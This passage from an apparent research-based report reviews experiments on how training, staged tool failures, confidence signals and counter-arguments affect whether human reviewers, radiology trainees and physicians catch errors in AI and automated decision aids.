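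In their mathematical version, each remembered case has a lesson, either "let the AI answer" or "answer yourself". It also has a radius, which sets how similar a new case must be for the lesson to apply. If no remembered case is close enough, the person falls back on habit, such as using the AI whenever they feel unsure. If several are close enough, the lessons vote in proportion to their similarity:

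support for the AI = total similarity to cases with the lesson "let the AI answer" ÷ total similarity to all remembered cases in range

For example, suppose someone remembers that the AI was right about a football question and wrong about a music question. A new question about a World Cup song has a similarity of 0.6 to the football question and 0.9 to the music question. Support for the AI is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9), or 40%, so the person answers the question themselves.

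To choose the examples, the trainer needs a set of cases and an estimate of whether the person or the AI would do better on each. A program then simulates the learner, tries every possible first example with every possible radius, keeps the combination that most reduces the learner's errors, and repeats the search for the next example. If the AI is weak on both law and music questions, but people already ignore it on law and trust it on music, the program picks a music example because it prevents many errors, while a law example would change nothing.

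The program can require every case within an example's radius to have the same lesson. If it does, choosing examples one at a time achieves at least 63% of the error reduction from the best set of the same size. This guarantee applies only to learners who behave like the simulated one.

In one set of simulations, 30 examples left the learner 6.4 percentage points below the best achievable accuracy when the program had full information, 6.9 points below when it didn't know the learner's habits, and 13.5 points below when it didn't know where the learner made mistakes. If real reviewers are similar, trainers should find out which cases their staff get wrong without the tool before choosing examples.

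### Half the participants learned the lesson

Mozannar and colleagues then tested the method on 150 online workers, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The researchers simulated the AI because a real question-answering model had only a few small areas of error. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others, a clearer split than most real tools will show.

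One group of 50 worked through nine selected examples. After each, they saw the right answer and the AI's answer. They also saw two contrasting cases from either side of the region's edge, where opposite actions were right, and a list of words typical of the region. They then wrote a rule in their own words, which stayed on the screen during the test. A second group of 50 studied examples chosen with LIME, the explanation method described earlier, and did not see the contrasting cases. The remaining 50 received no teaching.

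The test had 15 questions, and the AI was right on seven. Participants could answer each question themselves or press a button to let the AI answer. The untaught group could see the AI's answer before pressing the button, but the taught groups could not, so the comparison understates the benefit of teaching if seeing the answer helped. Scores are out of 100, with partial credit for answers that share words with the right one.

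| Group | Overall score | When answering themselves | When letting the AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected examples, all 50 | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| Selected examples, 25 with accurate rules | 62.8 | 73.9 | 53.4 |
| Selected examples, 25 with inaccurate rules | 53.5 | 60.6 | 50.0 |
| LIME examples | 52.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 |
| No teaching, AI's answer visible | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |

Half the participants in the selected-examples group wrote accurate rules naming the topics on which the AI was good or bad. Others wrote rules that were too broad, such as "AI is good at people", or unrelated to the topic. Only 14 of the 50 participants in the LIME group wrote accurate rules, so the selected examples and contrasting cases taught the pattern to more people.

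Knowing the pattern may not have caused the higher scores, because people who read carefully enough to spot the AI's weak topics were probably better at answering questions anyway.

Participants who knew the pattern also often failed to apply it. Those with accurate rules scored 53.4 points, even though their rules were on the screen. Pressing the button at random would have earned about 46.7 points, because the AI was right on 7 of 15 questions, and pressing it only on the AI's good topics would have earned 100. Trainers should therefore check whether reviewers can apply a rule to new cases as well as state it.

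### Rules written by software

Because half the participants had described the regions badly, the next study automated the descriptions. The method in Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, has four steps:

1. Researchers record people's decisions without the AI, and how often untrained people rely on it when they have it.
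2. Software places similar cases close together and searches for regions where people would make fewer errors if they changed their habit, either by using the AI more or by ignoring it.
3. A language model describes each region in words.
4. The software looks for cases that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and the language model revises it.

One task was to spot traffic lights in poor-quality images taken from a car. MIT News gives one example rule, "ignore AI when it is a highway during the night". The trainee sees a blurry highway scene at night with the AI's prediction, then either says whether there is a traffic light or uses the prediction. After a wrong answer, the trainee sees the right one and how well people and the AI do on such images. At the end of the session, the trainee repeats the exercises they got wrong.

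This training raised accuracy by 5.2% compared with no training. It made no difference in a second task, which used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge across many academic subjects. Showing people the advice to use or ignore the AI, without training them, made them do worse on these questions.

The difference may arise because knowing where an AI is weak helps only if the person is stronger there. If the AI is right on 60 of 100 night-time images and people are right on 80, ignoring the AI gains 20 right answers. If the AI is also right on 60 of 100 law questions but people are right on only 45, ignoring it loses 15. The best rule for the law questions is therefore to use the AI, and people who already do so gain nothing from learning that rule.

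The regions may also be harder to recognise in text. A driver can easily see that it is night and the road is a highway, but two chemistry questions may look alike even though the AI can answer only one of them. These explanations are the author's, and the results on the two tasks can't show which is correct.

Both studies also used AI from 2023 or earlier, and regions of error differ from model to model. If an update fixes the model's trouble with night scenes, reviewers who still follow the old rule will reject good advice. An organisation using this method would need to repeat the search after every substantial update and retrain its reviewers when the rules change.

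### Lung scans with and without AI in training

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on whether medical trainees should learn with AI present. The participants were 576 trainees at a large Chinese teaching hospital, all new to reading scans. Everyone attended a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. In some workshops, software outlined the nodule (a small lump in the lung), estimated the probability that it was malignant and listed seven features, such as its volume and location.

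In the first experiment, 336 trainees attended a workshop and then took a test in which they judged 30 scans, half of them malignant. The researchers randomly assigned the trainees to have AI in the workshop, the test, both or neither. The software was right on 25 of the 30 scans, and trainees who used it knew it could be wrong.

| AI in workshop | AI in test | Accuracy | Cancers found | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected |
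|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% | 79% | | |
| Yes | No | 71.0% | 75% | | |
| No | Yes | 75.5% | 71% | 22.8% | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% | 83% | 15.5% | 65.5% |

The last two columns are the false override rate and the catch rate from the formula at the start. Trainees who had AI in both phases corrected about 3.3 of the software's 5 errors but changed about 3.9 of its 25 right answers to wrong ones, so they finished slightly below the software's accuracy of 83.3%. Those who first used the AI in the test also corrected about 3.3 errors, but changed 5.7 right answers to wrong ones. The AI workshop reduced false overrides but did not change the catch rate. The workshop was meant to teach diagnosis, which may be why trainees got no better at spotting the software's mistakes. Trainers could instead let the tool fail without warning during practice, as researchers in Berlin did.

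He and colleagues do report a higher catch rate under a second definition, in which the software counts as calling a scan malignant only if it gave a probability of at least 95%. Trainees from the AI workshop rejected 81.2% of wrong advice, and the others 70.5%. But this definition raises the number of "wrong" verdicts from 5 to 13 by adding malignant scans that the software had rated between 50% and 95%. A trainee who saw 80% and called the scan malignant would count as having overruled the software. The higher catch rate is therefore weak evidence that the workshop taught people to catch errors.

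Trainees who had AI only in the test were more accurate than those who never had it because they raised far fewer false alarms, but they also missed more cancers. If missing a cancer is more than about three times as harmful as a false alarm, their errors did more harm overall. Trainees who had AI in both training and the test did not miss significantly more cancers than those who never had it.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

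Some organisations ask more than one person to review a decision, and the AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match. A second reviewer adds little if both make the same mistakes. To measure this, He and colleagues took the majority verdict of three trainees at a time from the same group.

| AI in workshop | AI in test | Accuracy of three-person majority | Accuracy if their errors were unrelated |
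|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Yes | No | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| No | Yes | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 88.8% | 90.8% |

The majority did better than the average individual in every group. Shared errors did the most harm when trainees had AI in the workshop but not in the test, perhaps because they had all learned from the software to look for the same features. If an organisation trains all its reviewers on one set of annotated examples, a second opinion may likewise help less than it expected.

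With AI in both phases, the majority vote of three trainees was right on 88.8% of scans and beat the software by more than five percentage points, although the average trainee did not. These committees were simulated, and three people who discussed a scan might influence each other. Using three reviewers also triples the staff time.

### Judgement after the AI is gone

A reviewer who can judge a case only with the tool's help will find it hard to notice when the tool is wrong. In the first experiment, the AI workshop raised accuracy on scans judged without the AI from 67.8% to 71.0%, or about one more correct scan in every 30. In the second experiment, with 240 trainees, one group used the AI for the first 15 scans and then worked without it. On the remaining scans, that group did better than trainees who had never had the AI, and shared fewer errors.

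Other recent studies found the opposite. He and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students who got complete maths solutions from a language model did worse once they lost access to it. They also cite a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin, in which software developers who used AI to learn a programming library later understood it less well and had more trouble finding bugs.

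He and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from complete answers that people can copy without thinking, especially if people see them before trying the problem. The lung software gave a probability, but it also showed the nodule and its measurements, so trainees could connect the prediction to something visible in the scan. Differences between maths, programming and radiology could also explain the conflicting results.

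Trainers could reduce the risk of copying by asking reviewers to decide each practice case before they see the tool's recommendation. These first decisions would also show which cases reviewers get wrong on their own. The simulations of example selection suggest that this is the most useful information for choosing the next set of cases.

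## The Berlin experiments: warning operators of failures or letting them experience one

The lung-scan workshop taught trainees to reject good advice less often, but they caught no more of the software's mistakes. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tried a more direct method, making the tool fail during training. They compared people who had experienced a failure with people who had only heard that failures were possible. Experiencing a failure made people check more and miss fewer later failures, but the benefit was limited to the kind of failure they had experienced.

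### The simulated spacecraft

The experiments used versions of AutoCAMS, a simulation of the life-support system in a spacecraft cabin. The system keeps oxygen, pressure, temperature and other values in range by itself until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a failed sensor. An automated aid then raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and recommends what to do. The operator orders a repair, which takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis was right. The operator also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, so checking the aid takes time away from other work.

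The aid can name the wrong fault, which may lead to a commission error, or miss a fault and raise no alarm, which may lead to an omission error. The operator can avoid both errors by checking tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values. Each reading appears only when the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the computer's log records what the operator looked at.

This allowed the researchers to measure checking directly. For each fault, they worked out which readings a full check of the diagnosis would need, and compared that list with the readings the operator opened before ordering the repair:

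checking score = listed readings opened ÷ all listed readings

If the list for a leaking valve has four readings and the operator opens three, the score is 0.75. An operator who accepts the diagnosis without looking scores 0. The score doesn't depend on whether the aid was right, so it can identify a complacent operator before anything goes wrong, whereas a catch rate can be measured only after the aid has made wrong recommendations.

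The score depends on what the researchers put on the list. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a long list of useful readings and a shorter list of those needed to settle the question. In one experiment, operators opened fewer of the useful readings over time but still opened about 93.5% of the necessary ones. They would have seemed increasingly complacent if judged by the long list alone, although they had mostly learned which readings they could skip.

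### Training with wrong diagnoses

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published the first full comparison in 2008, with 24 participants. One group only heard that the aid could fail, while the other received a few wrong diagnoses from it during training. In the test that followed, the second group checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly.

Manzey and colleagues report that about 21% of the 24 participants, or five people, followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, and that these people had generally checked less than the others. Five people are too few to show whether the training reduced errors as well as increasing checking.

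The group's 2006 paper on this method found that people who had met wrong diagnoses in training did not look at the readings more often when no alarm was showing. They had become more careful about the aid's diagnoses, but apparently still relied on its alarms to notice faults.

### Training with missed alarms

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested whether the reverse also holds by training people with missed alarms instead. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they practised with the aid on ten faults, after the experimenters had told them all that it could fail and that they should cross-check it.

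The aid missed two of the ten practice faults for half the students and made no mistakes for the other half. Students recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done, so nobody in the first group could finish training unaware of the misses.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

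| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the tenth fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the thirteenth fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The groups were small. For the tenth fault, these percentages correspond to about eight people out of ten in one group and two out of eleven in the other. Still, a difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.01).

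The students who had only received a warning caught up as soon as the aid missed a fault in the test. They seem to have learned something from that one failure that they had not learned from the warning. The thirteenth fault was probably no easier to spot than the tenth, because the other group overlooked both equally often.

None of this helped the students catch the wrong diagnosis at the end. About 74% of them followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. By then every student had been through two missed alarms in the test, and half had been through two more in training. During the first nine faults, students in every group had also opened only about 60% of the readings useful for checking the diagnosis.

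But checking did matter. Students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the useful readings during those nine faults, while students who followed it had opened 49%.

Trainees therefore become wary of the kind of failure they have experienced. Bahner and colleagues point out that this is partly good, since an operator who can tell a reliable function from an unreliable one doesn't waste time checking both equally. But training then has to include a failure of every function that can fail. Suppose a benefits tool flags suspicious claims and recommends whether to stop payment. An officer who has seen it overlook a forged payslip may look harder at claims without a flag, yet still accept a recommendation to stop someone's payments.

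### One earlier failure compared with none

Neither of these small studies showed that experiencing a failure reduces commission errors. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested this with 88 engineering students. Again, all the students first learned to diagnose faults by hand and were warned to cross-check the aid every time.

Half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All the students then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The students expected the session to last longer than it did, so they could not guess that a final test was coming.

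| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| All students | 9 of 44 (20.5%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

This is the best evidence in the series that experience reduces commission errors, but it rests on 11 errors. Reichenbach and colleagues report p < 0.03 from a chi-squared test. Fisher's exact test, which is better for such small counts, gives about 0.049. The direction of the effect is believable, especially alongside the earlier results on checking, but its size is very uncertain.

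A long run of good advice had no significant effect, though the researchers had expected it to make people careless. Among students who had not experienced an earlier failure, fewer followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5.

The catch rate in the review formula rose from 79.5% to 95.5%. If a tool is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, reviewers would correct about 8 more of its 50 errors. The gain would vanish if the same training led them to reject 8 more of the 950 right recommendations, which is less than 1% of them.

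Neither Bahner and colleagues nor Reichenbach and colleagues report how often students rejected correct diagnoses. The number was probably small, because the readings showed unambiguously whether a diagnosis was right. Students who had experienced a failure also didn't spend significantly longer checking. A reviewer with an ambiguous file doesn't have such clear evidence to keep them from becoming too suspicious.

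### Trust recovers, but checking stays high

Reichenbach and colleagues also asked students at intervals to rate their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. They compared the two groups that received 20 correct diagnoses.

Trust was fairly high in both groups after the introduction to the aid. Among students who had not yet experienced a failure, it rose further as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, then fell sharply after the wrong diagnosis at the end, to slightly below its starting level. Among those who experienced a failure at the beginning, trust dropped at once and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It then rose slowly, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the one mistake. The second failure lowered it again, but by less.

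Over the whole session, students who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap did not close as their trust returned. A manager who relied on a trust survey would have concluded that the lesson was wearing off, even though the students were still checking almost all the necessary readings.

The researchers explain these results with two feedback loops. In the first, good advice raises trust, trust reduces checking, and if nothing goes wrong, the operator learns that less checking is fine. In the second, a failure lowers trust and increases checking, and this effect is stronger. The trust ratings fit this account well. The checking data support only the failure loop, because students who received only good advice did not check significantly less as the session went on. Two hours may have been too short for such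 carelessness to develop.

### Opening the right reading and missing what it shows

More checking doesn't always reveal the error. Manzey and colleagues' other experiment compared three versions of the aid, which differed in how much of the repair work they did, with a group that had no aid. All 42 students with an aid had been warned to check it. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

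Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to tell that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, as if they had noticed something didn't fit. Those who followed the aid went through the readings at their usual pace.

In the experiment with 88 students, the simulation stopped as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong, and the researchers asked what the readings had shown. Six of the 11 students who followed the diagnosis had not completed the check. Of the five who had, only one could report the contradictory readings correctly. Three others remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although it had been much too low. Of the 77 who caught the error, all but four could recall everything they had checked.

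This is direct evidence of the "looking but not seeing" effect described earlier for prescribing software. In an office, a log of opened documents would not show it. A trainer could instead close the file after a practice decision and ask, "What monthly income did the payslip show?" If the payslip and the tool's summary give different figures and the reviewer repeats the one from the summary, the reviewer has opened the payslip without reading it properly.

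How difficult a check is also affects whether people do it. Students in the three-aid experiment opened nearly all the necessary readings when two were enough to confirm a diagnosis. When they also had to change a setting and watch what happened, those with the most automated of the three aids tended to skip that step. In casework, the equivalent might be phoning an employer, which a busy reviewer is more likely to skip than reading a document already in the file.

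### Whether training can prevent automation bias

These results seem to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. According to its abstract, automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", and complacency "cannot be overcome with simple practice". Yet two years later, Manzey and colleagues wrote that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure.

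The Berlin results fit the claim about instructions well. In the experiments on missed alarms, three aids and earlier failures, all the students received a warning to check the aid. Among those who had not yet experienced a wrong diagnosis, between 20% and 74% still followed one. The experiments compared a warning alone with a warning plus experience. They had no group without a warning, which might have done even worse, so they don't prove that warnings are useless.

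Practice with a tool that always works gives people no errors to find. Students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses were not significantly better at catching the wrong one than students who worked through 5.

The claim about training is true only if "prevented" means eliminated. The share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis fell from 20.5% to 4.5% with exposure to failures, but some still overlooked a fault or followed a wrong diagnosis after meeting the same kind of failure. The reasonable reading is that exposure reduces automation bias without removing it. Citing the review as a reason not to train reviewers would therefore misuse it, but a manager who relies on training alone should still expect some wrong recommendations to get through.

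### From a spacecraft to a case file

Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison with people who review a current AI tool's recommendations at work. Until someone does, the case for letting office reviewers experience a failure depends on how similar their work is to that of the operators in the experiments.

A caseworker, like an operator in the simulation, receives a recommendation, can check the evidence behind it, and has other work waiting. Some of the errors are also similar. A tool might recommend stopping a housing benefit because the claimant has a second income, when in fact someone entered the same job twice. The caseworker can settle the matter by opening the payslips, just as an operator can by checking a flow rate.

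Workers cannot use the documents in the file to check other recommendations, such as a prediction that a claimant will probably run up an overpayment within a year. The Berlin experiments give little reason to think that experiencing a failure would improve workers' judgement about forecasts like those in Allegheny and Colorado, though it might still make them look for incorrect inputs.

The students also had skills that many reviewers lack. They could diagnose faults by hand before they saw the aid, and nearly everyone without an aid solved the fault on which it failed. Checking works only if the person can recognise a contradiction. The least experienced radiologists in the mammogram study could not do so reliably, even with the images in front of them. Reviewers like these need to learn the job itself before they are taught to distrust the tool.

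Feedback also comes faster in the simulation, where a wrong repair fails within minutes. A caseworker who wrongly stops a payment may never find out, or may find out only after an appeal months later. Reviewers will therefore learn little about a tool's failures from everyday work, which is a strong reason to stage failures using files whose answers are already known. Reading about documented disasters is probably closer to being warned of a failure than to experiencing one, although the Berlin group did not test this.

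The experiments were also short. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects take months or years to develop in real workplaces, while a laboratory has to produce them in hours. Checking stayed high for two hours after a failure, which is little evidence that it would stay high for a year. An office could test this by slipping known wrong recommendations into practice sets at intervals and repeating the exposure when reviewers catch fewer of them.

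A trainer who tries this must decide how often the practice tool should fail. In the missed-alarm study, the aid missed two of ten practice faults, far more than an organisation would tolerate from a real tool. Reviewers who met that many failures might go back to work believing the real tool is much worse than it is, so the trainer should tell them its actual error rate afterwards.

In the experiments, operators who became wary of missed alarms did not become warier of wrong diagnoses. The experiments don't show whether a reviewer who has caught a duplicated payslip will also notice an outdated address, or a letter the tool never received. Until someone tests this, the cautious approach is to include in the practice files each kind of error the tool is known to make, with at least one file it should have flagged but did not. Most of the files should still have correct recommendations, so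 that the trainer can see whether reviewers have started rejecting those too.

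## Physicians trained in AI who still followed wrong advice

An organisation may prefer to send its reviewers on a general AI course because staged failures take work to prepare. Two trials in Pakistan tested doctors who had taken such courses. In the first, wrong advice still lowered the doctors' diagnostic scores considerably. In the second, extra on-screen information raised the doctors' scores.

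### Twenty hours of training, then six cases

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran the first trial between June and August 2025. They describe it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which has since appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course on what large language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically. The course probably goes well beyond the AI Act's softened literacy duty.

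Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources. Half the physicians received unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

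The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planned errors as subtle but clinically significant, and identifiable by trained doctors. For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their top diagnosis and up to three next steps. Under the entry's marking scheme, the best top diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative 9, and most other correct items one each. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

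| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted fall (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis score | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Another registration of the trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave only two points for the best top diagnosis and one for a reasonable alternative. The choice of scheme affects the reasoning score, because a wrong diagnosis loses far more points when the best one is worth 18. It doesn't affect the top diagnosis score, because a reasonable alternative earns half marks under both schemes.

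The physicians given flawed advice still received sound advice on three cases. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted drops on the flawed cases alone were about twice as large as the drops across all cases, at 28 and 37 points.

### Why the trial can't measure the course

Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained physicians, so it shows that the course did not prevent the effect but not how large the effect would have been without it. The results therefore don't prove that AI literacy training doesn't work.

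The course gave no protection if untrained physicians would also have lost 14 points, but it halved the loss if they would have lost 28. It could even have increased the loss, if physicians who knew less about ChatGPT would have been warier of it and lost only 8.

To find out, researchers would need four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each with sound or flawed advice. The effect of the course would then be:

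protection from training = fall among untrained physicians − fall among trained physicians

The university planned for 25 physicians in each of two groups, which it expected to be enough to detect a fall of 8 points. Detecting an 8-point difference between two falls would take about 200 physicians in total, because that difference combines the uncertainty of four averages instead of two.

An earlier trial in Pakistan has the same limitation. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained physicians completed the study. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The abstract concludes that AI education is critical, but both groups had received it, so the trial measured the benefit of the model, not of the training.

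The model helped physicians much more in Pakistan than in a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, but the difference may not be due to training. Goh's 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the physicians without a model in Pakistan scored only 42.6%. The participants or the cases must have differed a great deal between the two trials, and either could account for the larger benefit in Pakistan.

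### Planted errors and a 2024 model

The size of the fall is uncertain because the study had 44 physicians and only three flawed cases. The confidence intervals exclude zero by a wide margin, but a different set of three errors might have been much easier or harder to spot.

The advice was also wrong in half the cases, far more often than a useful tool's would be. If it were wrong in one case out of ten and each wrong recommendation still led to a loss of 28 points, the average loss would be 2.8 points. But physicians who seldom saw an error might check the advice less, and each error would then lead to a larger loss.

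The trial measured how physicians responded to errors the researchers had planted, so it matters less that ChatGPT-4o dates from 2024 and that later models make fewer mistakes.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. A course about how language models work may therefore miss part of the reason physicians follow wrong advice, which is that people have trouble judging advice on a question they can't settle themselves.

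*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that access to a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the advice came with a citation that supported it, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but physicians resisted incorrect advice 35% of the time, down from 92%. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because physicians may have been readier to call a source supportive when they already found the answer convincing. Still, trainers who teach reviewers to check citations should add that a genuine source can support a claim that is wrong for the patient at hand.

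### A confidence signal for each case

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) next tested a change to what physicians saw on screen, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The 72 participants, again physicians with AI training, could consult advice on six vignettes. The advice now came from ChatGPT-5.1, and again contained planted errors for three of the vignettes. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw two pieces of information about its reliability.

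The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets. The second was a coloured light showing a rating of the individual recommendation. According to the registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models, one of them GPT-5.1 itself, each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is at or above that but below 100%, and green if it is 100%.

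Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%. If the three models rate a diagnosis at 90%, 80% and 70%, the average is 80% and the light is red. If they rate it at 100%, 95% and 90%, the average is 95% and the light is orange. The red light gives the physician a reason to look harder at the first case, but doesn't show what is wrong with it.

Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is probably real but could be very small.

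Neither trial's abstract separates the results for right and wrong advice. For the second trial this is a serious gap, because a warning light could make physicians reject good advice as well as bad. With three cases of each kind, quite different effects would produce the same average. The effects in this table are invented:

| Effect on cases with wrong advice | Effect on cases with right advice | Average in the trial | Average if advice were right 90% of the time |
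|---|---|---|---|
| +15.2 points | 0 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| +20.2 points | −5 points | +7.6 | −2.5 |
| +5.2 points | +10 points | +7.6 | +9.5 |

In the second row, the light exposes errors very well but would still lower scores in a hospital where the advice is usually right. A hospital considering such a light would need the separate figures to tell which row applies to it. The researchers planned to compare the effect across the three colours, which would partly answer that question.

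Planted errors may also make the light seem more reliable than it is. When a researcher changes a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, the three rating models probably wouldn't have made that error themselves, so they have a good chance of detecting it. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the rating models may make the same one and rate it highly. Physicians would then see an encouraging colour beside a wrong diagnosis. People seem to respond to such colours, as the child-protection teams did when a score turned red.

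The treatment group saw both pieces of information, so the trial can't show which of them helped. This matters for training because a trainer could teach reviewers the model's overall accuracy in a minute, but can't tell them in advance which recommendations will be doubtful.

### Arguments for both answers

Another way to counter bias is to have reviewers consider the opposite answer before settling on one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with 192 people recruited online. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits one's beliefs, so a reviewer who expects a model to be right may read everything it produces as support for its answer.

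Each participant answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first gave their own answer to each question, then questioned the model in a chat and could revise their answer. Before the chat, half of them also read two arguments written by a language model, one for each answer. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on exactly three of each participant's four questions.

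| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before using the model | 55% |
| After the chat, without the two arguments | 69% |
| After the chat, with the two arguments | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

When the model was wrong, participants who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate than those who had not, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. Those who read the arguments also moved less towards the model's answer. On average, someone who began undecided would have ended up about 74% sure of that answer after reading the arguments, and 83% sure without them.

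There was no significant improvement overall. Only a quarter of the questions involved wrong answers, so even a large gain on those would have raised the total by just a few points. Participants who had read the arguments also gave final probabilities that matched the right answers less well, as measured by the Brier score, a standard way to assess the accuracy of probability estimates.

All the participants went through a tutorial, typically lasting 18 minutes, that taught ways to question the model, such as asking for specific facts before asking for an answer, or presenting each answer as a separate true-or-false question. The 192 participants faced 192 questions in total on which the model was wrong, and they got 72 of them right, a catch rate of 37.5%. Overall accuracy of about 71% implies that they also turned about 18% of the model's right answers into wrong ones (the false override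 rate). When a model is right 75% of the time, review improves accuracy only if the catch rate is more than three times the false override rate, which here means above about 53%.

Even 37.5% is generous to the participants, because in 20 of those 72 conversations the model itself had switched to the right answer. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. Questioning a model can expose its errors, but these participants did it too rarely to outperform the model working alone. Telling half of them about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

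In a second experiment, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and could research them online, as people who use AI are often advised to do. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. One group also had guidance from GPT-4 on how to do the research, which gave no overall advantage.

### Whether training is the wrong remedy

Critics object that training asks individuals to make up for faults in the system around them. They argue that a course can't fix a screen that hides the evidence, a queue that is too long or managers who discourage overrides, and that it gives the organisation someone to blame when an error gets through. The researcher Ben Green made an early version of this objection in 2022.

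Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, such as editing files or making payments. They cite Green, among others, for the point that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do, with little attention to whether people can realistically do it at each decision. Companies and policymakers tell users to check for mistakes but rarely give them the means to do so. Users who must approve one action after another stop paying attention, and the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it.

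The argument about volume applies less to decision-support tools, because a reviewer with one score and one file has less to read than someone overseeing an agent, but the argument about skill applies fully. Mitchell and colleagues claim that people who oversee automation gradually lose the skills they need to oversee it, because they seldom do the task themselves. Sánchez found only one study that tested this directly in medicine. Nineteen experienced endoscopists in Poland found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison over a few months, and a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. If the decline is real, a single course at the start of a job won't prevent it.

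Mitchell and colleagues still recommend training, including regular practice at the task without AI, as one of six kinds of measure. The others cover interface design, which decisions need human approval, monitoring, workload, and the reviewer's role. For example, they recommend that reviewers not gain from approving the output and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends training that includes cases known to be wrong, along with ensuring that reviewers know they are allowed to override the AI, have the relevant information when they decide, and can override it without harm to their careers. Nobody has tested either set of proposals as a whole.

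A simple calculation shows how far the objection goes. To correct a wrong recommendation, a reviewer has to check it, recognise the error and be willing and able to act on it. The catch rate is therefore:

catch rate = share of errors checked × share of those recognised × share of those acted on

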